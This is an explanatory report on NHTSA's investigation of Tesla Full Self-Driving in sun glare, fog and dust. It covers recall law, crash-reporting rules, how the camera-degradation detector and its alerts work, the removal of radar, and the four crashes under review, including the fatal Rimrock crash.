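# NHTSA's investigation of Tesla Full Self-Driving in poor visibility: from preliminary evaluation to possible recall

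## The regulator, the law and the driving system

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, has been investigating crashes of Teslas using the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human in the driver's seat must supervise it. NHTSA is examining whether the software responds properly when its cameras lose a clear view of the road, and whether it warns the driver in time.

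NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, most of the Teslas on US roads, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. As of early December 2026, the case was still open and had not led to a recall.

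### Certification and the duty to recall

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no official has to approve a new car before it goes on sale. The company declares, after exercising "reasonable care", that the car meets every federal safety standard that applies to it. NHTSA has written those standards since 1967 but certifies nothing itself, as its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains. Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority tests and approves each model before it goes on sale.

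Standards also tend to lag behind technology. In an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) acknowledged that it has traditionally set standards only after a technology has proved itself, and that this takes time. It can act on defects sooner, because it can investigate a product already on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, whether or not a standard covers the technology. For this purpose, the agency counts software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment. Some commenters on the draft bulletin questioned that interpretation, and NHTSA replied that the statute was unequivocal.

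The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, usually called the Safety Act, is now part of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Two of its definitions govern the Tesla case. A "defect" includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. "Motor vehicle safety" means that a vehicle performs in a way that protects people from "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by its design, construction or performance, and from unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident.

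The definition of "defect" is circular, so the courts have had to work out what it means. As NHTSA reads their rulings, a vehicle or component is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes any owner carelessness that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. "Significant" means more than trivial, and need not be a large share of the cars. The agency does not have to discover why the failures occur, since the performance record can be enough. If investigators do know the cause of a hazard in software, NHTSA considers the defect to exist even if no failure has yet occurred on the road. A defect must also relate to safety before it can support a recall, and that depends on which risks count as "unreasonable", a question the courts have considered since the 1970s.

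The manufacturer has the first duty to act. Under section 30118 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners, purchasers and dealers. It must then remedy the defect free of charge. The remedy can be an over-the-air (wireless) update, so a recall does not always require a trip to a workshop.

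According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a public guide to its procedures, a manufacturer has five working days to file its report from the point at which it "knew or should have known" of the safety defect. This standard is tighter than "decides in good faith", which might seem to let a company put off the duty by not deciding. The company must send letters to owners within 60 days of that report. If it does not act, NHTSA can hear its arguments, make a formal decision and order the recall.

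### The stages of an investigation

Formal investigations are a small part of ODI's work. In 2019 it received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers chose to issue recalls after informal discussions. The table follows NHTSA's guide for cases that become formal investigations.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Screening | ODI staff review complaints, crash reports and manufacturers' data, and rank possible hazards by severity and frequency. |
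| Preliminary evaluation | ODI opens a formal case, questions the manufacturer and assesses whether the evidence supports a finding of unreasonable risk. |
| Engineering analysis | ODI gathers further information and may commission tests, inspections or studies. |
| Recall or closure | The manufacturer recalls the vehicles, or ODI closes the case because the evidence falls short. |

NHTSA questions the manufacturer through an information request, a letter that the company must answer or risk civil penalties. Most defect cases that end in a recall do so without a formal finding, because the manufacturer files a recall report while the investigation is still running. NHTSA records these as "influenced" recalls. After closing an investigation, ODI can return to the subject if new information appears.

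Under NHTSA's guide, ODI may request a recall based on a preliminary evaluation alone if the evidence is sufficient. In the FSD case, it chose to continue investigating. The Reuters story that KSL carried in March 2026 instead describes an engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall.

ODI opens a recall query, a different kind of investigation, when it doubts that an earlier recall was adequate. It opened one after Tesla recalled Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, in December 2023.

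At the screening stage, ODI ranks hazards with a grid. The generic example in the guide takes account of whether a typical driver would notice the fault, for instance through a warning light, a message or an audible alert. A fault that can cause severe or fatal injury gets the highest rating from the second of five frequency levels upward if drivers get little or no warning, but only from the fourth if they can readily detect it. ODI uses such grids to set priorities, not to decide whether a defect exists in law. The example is directly relevant to FSD because it shows why a missing alert can be a safety problem in itself, apart from the hazard it should have warned about.

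### What FSD does, and what it leaves to the driver

Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and drivers use it mainly on highways. FSD attempts most of the journey, following a route, changing lanes, turning at intersections and responding to traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla offered it as an option on the Model S and X from the 2016 model year, the Model 3 from 2017, the Model Y from 2020 and the Cybertruck from 2023. The company first released it as a "Beta" and later renamed it Full Self-Driving (Supervised). NHTSA's investigation covers both.

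Despite the difference in ambition, Autopilot and FSD belong to the same regulatory category. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and NHTSA has adopted its scale. The agency's crash-reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets out the grades:

- At Level 1 the car can help with steering or with speed, but not with both at once.
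- At Level 2 it can control both together in some circumstances, while the human "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task".
- At Level 3 it does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 it needs no human on standby, provided it stays within certain conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

NHTSA calls Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving. According to NHTSA's opening document, Tesla labels FSD a "partial driving automation system". Partial driving automation is SAE's name for Level 2, so by Tesla's own description FSD is driver assistance. The level reflects the job Tesla gives the driver, not how well the software drives. A car that completes a hundred trips without help is still Level 2 if its driver has to watch the road on every one.

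This is also why the human remains the fallback. A Level 3 system must detect when the driver needs to take over and issue a request. The Level 2 definition doesn't require this, because the driver is supposed to be watching already and to step in unprompted. An attentive driver should notice when low sun blinds a camera and take the wheel, but one who has watched the car handle the same road for weeks may be paying little attention.

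NHTSA addressed that weakness in a 2016 bulletin, years before the FSD case. It urged manufacturers to design automated technology with foreseeable misuse in mind, and stated that it considers software that creates an unreasonable safety risk to be a defect that compels a recall. According to *Safety of automated vehicles gets government attention*, an article in the trade publication ISHN, NHTSA may treat a system that shares the driving with a human as an unreasonable risk, subject to recall, if the system does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who fails to retake control at a critical moment. Tesla's instruction to pay attention is therefore relevant to the case but does not settle it. However, the bulletin is guidance, and NHTSA stated explicitly that it was not setting binding rules.

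### How NHTSA hears about crashes

ODI learned of the four crashes that prompted the FSD investigation through the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. Before then, according to the agency's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, timely information about crashes involving automation was limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. The order requires the companies it names, 106 of them in 2026, to report certain crashes on public roads.

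For a Level 2 system such as FSD, a crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and at least one of these things happened: someone died, someone went to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver took over or the system disengaged shortly before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it.

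The company must report within five calendar days of receiving notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report whether or not it has verified the facts. If it later learns something materially new, it must file an update by the middle of the following month. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

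These rules took effect on June 16, 2025, after NHTSA amended them in April. The previous version required faster reports of serious crashes. The amendment abolished a one-day deadline and a separate ten-day report, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted. It also narrowed which crashes companies must report. Under the 2023 rules, a crash whose only consequence was an air bag deployment or a tow-away required a report within five days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). Since June 2025, a tow-away alone requires a report only if the car has automated driving at Level 3 or above. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.

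The tow-away change is probably the more important one for crashes in poor visibility. Tesla no longer has to report a crash in which a car using FSD leaves a foggy road and needs a tow truck, if no air bag deploys and no one is taken to a hospital. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA defended the narrower scope by saying that minor crashes are less likely to yield information it can act on, and that it also reads complaints and press reports. In the same notice it declined to require reports of near misses, so Tesla does not have to report a camera failure that the driver caught in time. It also rejected a request to exempt Level 2 systems altogether, because their reports had informed numerous investigations. NHTSA is keeping the order in its present form for now and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

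The reports have limits as evidence. A manufacturer may ask NHTSA to withhold the crash narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions the company designed the system for. Companies whose cars transmit data after a crash will also learn of and report more crashes than companies that rely on customers to tell them. NHTSA does not require companies to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so calculating a rate of FSD crashes in glare or fog requires data from elsewhere.

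## How FSD is meant to notice that its cameras cannot see

A Level 2 system does not have to ask its driver to take over, but Tesla built FSD to alert the driver when its cameras lose a clear view. NHTSA suspects a defect in the software responsible, which it calls the degradation detection system. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's July 2 letter to Tesla, describes the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". This wording covers both failing to detect fog and detecting it but alerting the driver too late.

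The case concerns only glare or airborne matter that the car cannot clear for itself and that stops FSD from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. It does not cover ordinary rain that wipers remove, darkness that headlights deal with, or bright light that a change of exposure can correct for.

### From the lens to the driver's hands

FSD uses eight cameras that together provide a 360-degree view around the car, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier of safety evidence the company compiled to win approval in Europe. Each camera focuses light onto a sensor, a grid of tiny cells that turn brightness into numbers. Neural networks use those numbers to locate the road, vehicles and people.

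Glare and fog degrade the image in different ways. Low sun can saturate the camera's pixels, so that they all give the same maximum reading and the outline of a car against the sky disappears. Some of the light also scatters in the windshield and lens, which spreads a haze over the rest of the picture. Fog and dust in the air scatter away the light from a distant car and add light from elsewhere, until the car blends into its background. The nearest stretch of road may still look sharp. A detector trained mainly on dirty lenses could detect a splash of mud but misclassify a foggy scene as a clear picture of an empty gray road.

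NHTSA's questions in the July letter imply a common design for the next step. Software gives the picture a score, such as its confidence that something has degraded the view, and compares that score with a fixed threshold. If the score crosses the threshold, the car can alert the driver. But the score comes from the same cameras whose failure it is supposed to reveal. If a radar detected a vehicle 300 feet ahead where the cameras showed open road, the mismatch would be a warning. With cameras alone, the software may be unable to tell an empty road from one where it has missed a vehicle.

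Tesla uses a neural network to detect camera "blindness", and it has already recalled cars in which that network was not always running. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* explains that, from software release 2023.32.4, cars with the company's Hardware 4 computer ran the network on the door-pillar cameras only when FSD was switched on. Drivers using Autosteer, the steering function of Autopilot, therefore got no alert if something blocked one of those cameras. UN rules require an alert in that situation and forbid the car to change lanes, so Tesla corrected the fault with an over-the-air update.

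Tesla argued that a blocked pillar camera alone posed no unreasonable risk, because its cameras' views overlap. That argument is weaker for a car driving into the sun, because a low sun can dazzle all the front-facing cameras at once. Hardware 3 cars have three of these cameras and Hardware 4 cars have two, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed*.

Even a correct detection takes time to reach the driver. NHTSA asked Tesla for four separate intervals:

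- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognizes it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to keep driving or disengage
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

The agency also asked which alerts each crashed car had issued, and one of its categories is "non-driver facing". So a car could log a loss of vision without telling the driver.

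FSD can also slow down instead of handing control back to the driver. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025) describes one owner's drive through a downpour. The car did not show its usual "FSD degraded" message, but it capped its speed and displayed a notice about poor road conditions. This response is sensible if the cap is low enough, although the notice was about the road rather than the cameras.

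The driver then has to notice the alert, look up, understand what is wrong, and steer or brake. Tesla monitors drivers through a cabin camera and sensors in the steering wheel. If a driver stays inattentive, Tesla says, the car escalates its warnings and then slows to a stop. But this system doesn't check whether the front cameras can see the road, so a driver who is looking ahead satisfies it even while glare is washing them out. That driver may have no reason to suspect that FSD no longer detects the car in front.

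### How much warning a driver needs

A simple illustration shows what "in time" means. Suppose a car is traveling at 70 mph, or about 103 feet per second, toward a stationary obstacle that FSD has not detected. The driver does nothing until the alert, then takes some time to react, and then brakes steadily to a stop. During braking the car's average speed is half its starting speed, so the warning has to come at least this long before the car would reach the obstacle:

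warning time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table uses assumed values, not measurements of FSD drivers. It gives braking as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A firm stop on a dry road is about 0.7 g, and the table uses 0.4 g for a wet road.

| Driver and road | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick driver, dry road | 1.5 s | 0.7 g | 388 ft | 3.8 s |
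| Slower driver, dry road | 2.5 s | 0.7 g | 490 ft | 4.8 s |
| Distracted driver, dry road | 5 s | 0.7 g | 747 ft | 7.3 s |
| Slower driver, wet road | 2.5 s | 0.4 g | 666 ft | 6.5 s |

A short delay in the warning can greatly increase the speed of impact. If the slower driver on a dry road gets 4 seconds of warning instead of 4.8, the car hits the obstacle at about 41 mph. With 2 seconds of warning, it hits at 70 mph because the driver has not yet touched the brake.

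A forward-collision system can time its warning to an obstacle's distance, but FSD cannot do this for an obstacle it has not detected. It has to alert the driver when the view degrades, whether or not anything is in the way, or else slow the car until it can stop within the distance it can see. If fog cuts that distance to 300 feet, the slower driver in the calculation can stop on a dry road only from about 50 mph or less. At 70 mph, even an immediate alert would come too late for an obstacle just beyond that distance.

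Reaction time is the least certain number in the table. It depends on what the driver was doing, how long the car had been driving itself, and whether the alert made the problem clear. Glare may also dazzle the driver, and then taking over helps less. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on how fast drivers react when they have to intervene, and for the criteria it used to recruit participants. The criteria matter because employees who know the system's weaknesses would probably react faster than ordinary owners.

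### The end of radar and the start of the detector

Until 2021 Teslas carried a forward radar as well as cameras. That May the company stopped installing radar in Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to discard on the way to full autonomy. Tesla named the new approach Tesla Vision. FSD stopped using radar input that summer with version 9, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported. The Model S and Model X lost their radars in mid-February 2022, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* (2022). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that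 an update also switched off the radar in older cars that still had one.

Tesla at first limited some Autopilot features on cars without radar, and until May 2022 it capped Autosteer on them at 75 mph, as Electrek (2022) reported. By then Tesla was also about to remove its ultrasonic sensors, short-range devices used mainly in parking.

According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update. Very little about that first version is public. The release notes for FSD Beta 10.6, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, mention a "new visibility network" with 18.5% less error. The notes do not explain what the network estimated, so it may or may not have been part of the detection system.

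NHTSA's July letter names two systems, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", without defining either. It asks how much data Tesla used to train, validate and test each one, how many of the examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and where Tesla set the "classification threshold". These questions suggest that the systems are software trained on labeled pictures rather than fixed rules such as "alert if the image is too bright". The mix of examples matters because a detector trained on thousands of muddy lenses but only a few dust storms may be poor at recognizing dust.

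The names suggest that the Legacy version came first and that the Ranker replaced or supplemented it. According to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. That update could be the Ranker, but NHTSA has not publicly said so. When the agency upgraded the case in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had told NHTSA only that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes then under review. In its July letter, NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had the Ranker installed.

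### Missed fog and false alarms

A detector can fail to alert the driver when the cameras cannot see, or raise an alert when they can. Changing the alert threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for 10,000 minutes of driving, during 100 of which the cameras are effectively blind. The software scores each minute from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that degradation is more likely, and alerts the driver if the score reaches the threshold.

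| Alert threshold | Blind minutes caught | Blind minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 30 more blind minutes but adds 89 false alarms, or about three for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches only 15 more and adds 891 false alarms, about 59 for each. At that threshold, the driver would hear a false alarm every ten minutes on average. Clear minutes vastly outnumber blind ones, so even a small error rate on clear roads produces many false alarms.

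A better detector would improve every row, so it matters whether Tesla's update made the software better at recognizing fog or only moved the threshold. NHTSA asked for the number of correct and mistaken results, both positive and negative, for each named system. If missed detections and false alarms both fell, the detector improved, but if false alarms fell while missed detections rose, Tesla may only have raised the threshold. The agency also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility, or the needless braking they cause, and whether any of those changes made the software miss more real cases.

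Tesla had good reason to worry about false alarms. The FSD alert of that period read "Full Self-Driving may be degraded. Bad weather detected" and came with a chime. In October 2024 a Cybertruck owner in Oregon complained that the chime had sounded almost every minute in a light drizzle. He said the truck "drove fine", but he had stopped using FSD that morning because of the chime, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Owner Criticizes FSD Rain Chime; Fix Coming in Update* (2024). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of Autopilot and AI software, replied that a release the following week would fix it. A Drive Tesla Canada writer who had also switched FSD off to escape the chimes welcomed the news in *Tesla to release FSD v12.5.6.2 this week*.

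Turning FSD off in bad weather is not clearly a safety failure, though, because it puts a human back in control when the cameras may be impaired. The greater danger is a driver who leaves FSD on and learns to ignore the chime. Tesla North found the chime annoying but thought it probably kept drivers alert.

The redesign reached employees in early November 2024 and customers soon afterward. Instead of repeating generic warnings, the car now named the camera with the limited view, showed a thumbnail of its picture and offered a tip for clearing it. Not a Tesla App reported that Model 3 and Model Y drivers could swipe this notice away. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla significantly improves dirty camera alerts in 2024.33.5* describes a one-time notification that afterward stayed in a menu. This suits a dirty lens, which stays dirty until someone wipes it, but works less well for glare, which the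 driver cannot wipe off and which can come and go with every bend in the road.

NHTSA has asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The timing and the missing chime match the redesign that Elluswamy promised, but the agency does not give a software version, so the two may not be the same. The update made the alert less noticeable without changing the threshold that triggers it. Drivers who are not looking at the screen will miss a silent message, and they may include drivers who are watching the road, as Tesla instructs. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons for the change and any tests of how it affects drivers' ability to recognize that they need to intervene. Tesla may have evidence that drivers respond just as well to the new alert.

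### Counting photons

In April 2025 a Wells Fargo analyst asked Musk how cars with only cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk answered that glare "does not blind the camera" because Tesla uses "direct photon count". According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, he called the method quite a big breakthrough and said a Tesla could drive "pretty much straight at the sun". He added that the cars probably see slightly better in fog than the average person.

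The method skips the image signal processor, which normally turns a camera's raw readings into a picture that looks right to people. The processor compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one, which can turn bright areas solid white. Tesla instead feeds the raw sensor data to its neural networks, according to 42HOW's (2022) account of a Tesla presentation. Despite the method's name, the system need not register photons one by one.

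Tesla was using the method long before the earnings call. The release notes for FSD Beta 10.9, published around the start of 2022 in Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta 10.9 brings improvements and paves way for further enhancements*, describe a switch from 8-bit processed images to 10-bit "photon count streams" in the network that detects static objects. Ten bits can record 1,024 levels of brightness, compared with 256 for eight bits. The network then found 3.9% more of the objects it was meant to detect, and its precision rose 1.7%. Later that year, Tesla also moved its main object detection network to photon count video and retrained it with an emphasis on low visibility, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v10.69.3.3 Release Notes*.

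These dates complicate the claim that photon counting solved the problem, because some version of it was in FSD before the fatal crash of November 2023. The car in that crash may not have had it, however, and the 2022 version may have been less capable than the one Musk described. NHTSA has asked Tesla to state for each crash whether the car had the capability and, if possible, whether it would have helped.

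Raw data preserves differences that processing would erase, which can help when the sun is near the edge of the picture. It cannot restore differences that the sensor never recorded, as when a cell has reached its maximum. It also cannot recover light that fog scattered before it reached the lens, though it can make better use of the faint contrast that is left.

There is little public evidence of how well it works. In May 2026 Musk posted two images of the same scene, one washed out by the sun and one in which cars and lane markings were visible. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) presented them as proof of progress, but also reported that some owners of Hardware 3 cars still had trouble when the sun shone directly into the lens. InsideEVs' *'All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better'* describes a video in which the driver of a Hardware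 3 car had to take over on a sunny day. Two chosen images and a viral clip can show that the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, but not how often it does either. Tesla was still working on the problem in August 2026, when it promised better understanding of "rare and low-visibility scenarios" in the notes for FSD v14.3.8, listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026).

If photon counting now lets FSD drive safely through glare it once could not handle, Tesla could reasonably raise the alert threshold to spare drivers some false alarms. But if the improvement is smaller than Tesla believes, a higher threshold would suppress alerts that drivers still need. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds because of photon counting, and which hardware and software versions have it.

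### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

As Electrek explained when Tesla dropped its ultrasonic sensors, the company argues that people designed roads for drivers who use their eyes, so a car with good cameras and a good enough neural network should manage with the same information. Tesla also cites cost. On the 2025 call, Musk criticized the robotaxi company Waymo for its expensive sensors and estimated that a Tesla costs about a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car.

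Musk's technical objection to radar is that adding it can make the combined system worse. Two sensors will sometimes give conflicting readings, and the software then has to choose between them. The radars in ordinary cars measure distance and relative speed well but locate objects only roughly. They may fail to distinguish a stopped car from a nearby sign or bridge, and software that relies on them too heavily may brake when nothing is in the way. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise".

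In the same exchange, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, says high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk before the company removed radar that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. A Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA now has, may show more of what the engineers thought.

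The engineering case for radar is strongest in the conditions at issue here, because radio waves pass through fog and dust with little loss and sunlight does not blind radar. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, offers less of an advantage. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but fog and dust scatter laser light much as they scatter sunlight. A car with lidar would therefore still need a detector that recognizes fog.

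Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But the company acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for weather or lighting. If drivers switched FSD off in fog, as some did in drizzle, its figures would improve without the system getting any better in fog. Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities do separate results by weather and time of day. They produced no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenarios, but a scenario could be as routine as a traffic light or a crosswalk, and the headline result does not measure performance in glare or fog.

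A more direct comparison would measure how far away each sensor can detect and classify an object as conditions worsen. NHTSA has asked Tesla for those distances in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. On the dry road in the earlier example, a car traveling at 70 mph needs about 234 feet to stop once it starts braking. If the software first recognizes a stopped vehicle at 200 feet, the car will hit it even if the software brakes instantly.

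## The preliminary evaluation, October 2024 to March 2026

When ODI opened PE24031 on October 17, 2024, NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of FSD's "system engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". This description did not yet single out the software that detects a degraded view. It would also cover a car that recognizes fog and warns its driver but drives on too fast.

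The evidence was four crash reports that Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars, and four crashes among so many may seem few. But FSD can fail in fog only when a driver is using it in fog, and public figures do not show how often that happens. ODI does not need a crash rate to open a preliminary evaluation, because the purpose of this stage is to find out whether a suspicion is sound. It set out to assess:

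- whether FSD's engineering controls can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately
- whether FSD has had other similar crashes, and what contributed to them
- whether Tesla has changed FSD in ways that affect its performance in these conditions, including when and why it made each change and how it judges the effect on safety

KSL's *US probes Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 2.4M cars after fatal crash* noted that a Model S using FSD hit and killed a motorcyclist near Seattle in April 2024. That crash is not among the four in the investigation.

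Michael Brooks, who directs the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, saw a change in NHTSA's approach. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KQED, that in the Autopilot investigation the agency was "kind of putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". The new investigation examines what the car can detect, though many of NHTSA's questions to Tesla still concerned the warnings drivers received.

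### The death near Rimrock

The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix, on November 27, 2023. It was just after 5 p.m., close to sunset. According to an Arizona Department of Public Safety statement reported by KQED, an earlier collision between two vehicles had closed the left lane. Two people in a Toyota 4Runner stopped and got out to direct traffic. The Tesla, a red Model Y, hit their vehicle and one of them, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, who died at the scene.

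The woman was Johna Story. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that blinding sun glare had caused the earlier collision too, that the Tesla struck Story "at high speed", and that hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology.

Bloomberg obtained video from the Tesla through public-records requests. According to Carscoops, the sun on the horizon makes the roadway impossible to see, but the video shows other signs of trouble: a car slowing in the right lane, vehicles stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waving at traffic to slow down. The Tesla veers left, then back toward the road, and hits the 4Runner and Story. The Tesla's driver wrote in a statement to police that cars had stopped in front of him and "by the time I saw them, I had no place to go".

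Other people had already had trouble in the same light, so the crash does not prove that a human driving without FSD would have done better. But the car in the right lane slowed down. An early alert that the cameras could no longer see the road might have prompted the Tesla's driver to slow down too, and FSD could also have slowed the Tesla without waiting for him.

Neither the driver's statement nor the police report mentions FSD. NHTSA knows it was engaged because Tesla reported the crash under the Standing General Order, seven months after it happened. The order applies if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so it is unclear whether the driver or the software made the final swerve.

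NHTSA dates the crash to November 28, a day later than the Arizona police do. NHTSA's date is probably in Coordinated Universal Time, which computer logs often use and in which a new day begins at 5 p.m. Arizona time.

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no trial will test Tesla's data about the crash.

### Dust, cloud and fog

Much less is public about the other three crashes. In the table, the places and vehicles come from Notebookcheck's *Tesla Model Y pedestrian fatality crash probed for FSD performance*, and the conditions come from Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

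| Month | Place | Tesla | Conditions | What it hit | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rimrock, Arizona | Model Y | Sun glare | A stopped 4Runner and a pedestrian | One death |
| January 2024 | Nipton, California | Model 3 | Dust storm | Another car | None |
| March 2024 | Red Mills, Virginia | Model 3 | Cloudy | Another car | None |
| May 2024 | Collinsville, Ohio | Model 3 | Fog | A stationary object | Minor injury |

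The Virginia entry is puzzling because cloud does not normally obscure a camera's view. NHTSA included the crash in a case about glare, fog and dust, so it presumably had other information about what the car's cameras could detect.

The Ohio crash is probably the one in a video that millions of people have watched online. On the morning of May 8, 2024, a Model 3 drove through heavy fog in Camden, Ohio, toward a crossing where a freight train was passing. It did not slow down, according to The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in 'full self-driving mode' failed*. The owner, Craig Doty, took over and swerved through the edge of the crossing, narrowly missing the train. He had minor injuries, according to AutoTrader.ca's *Tesla on 'Full-Self Driving' Almost Hits Passing Train* (2024). NBC San Diego's *A Tesla owner says his car's 'self-driving' technology failed* reports that Tesla documents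 show FSD was on. The link between the two accounts is an inference, based on the matching month, model, weather and injury, and on Camden being only a few miles from Collinsville.

Doty took responsibility for the crash and admitted that he may have become "complacent", but he also called the technology defective. Under the Safety Act, it could be defective even if he was at fault, because a car has to cope with carelessness that its manufacturer could foresee.

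### What NHTSA asked in November 2024

On November 5, 2024, ODI sent Tesla seven questions. In the covering text of NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), ODI suggested that the drivers in the four crashes may not have known that it was their job to choose the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Tesla leaves it to the driver to decide whether a road is too foggy for FSD, but drivers may assume that the car will decide. NHTSA therefore wanted to know whether FSD gives drivers enough information to make that decision while the car is moving.

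NHTSA attached an email that it had sent Tesla on May 14, 2024, five months before the investigation began. In briefings, Tesla had told ODI that it instructs drivers to stay vigilant in its manual, on its screens and in a YouTube video. The video had 212,500 views. But Tesla's X account was promoting posts in which drivers did little or nothing. One post, about a driver who sat back with his hands off the wheel, had 50.3 million views, more than 200 times as many as the video. Another was about a man who used FSD to reach an emergency room during a heart attack. ODI warned that such posts could lead people to see FSD as a chauffeur, and asked Tesla to revisit its messaging.

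None of the posts that ODI described was about fog or glare, and the email was a request rather than a finding. It is indirectly relevant to the case because a driver who thinks of the car as a chauffeur is less likely to switch FSD off when fog or glare obscures the road, and so depends more on an alert.

NHTSA defined a "subject crash" as one in reduced visibility with FSD engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash was over. The definition set no minimum severity and included crashes in which the Tesla hit nothing but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. The Standing General Order covers far fewer crashes, so Tesla had to search beyond the reports it had already filed.

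NHTSA told Tesla to include in this search cases where the car had detected reduced visibility or a customer had alleged it. A search of those records could miss a crash if the software did not detect the fog and the customer did not mention it. Such crashes matter most in a case about failed detection, and finding them may require someone to look at the video.

For each crash, Tesla had to report the software version, the speed at impact, the number of alerts about degraded visibility during that drive, and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also had to classify the alerts as visual only, visual with sound, or imperceptible to the driver. ODI could use this information to begin distinguishing several kinds of failure. The examples below are hypothetical.

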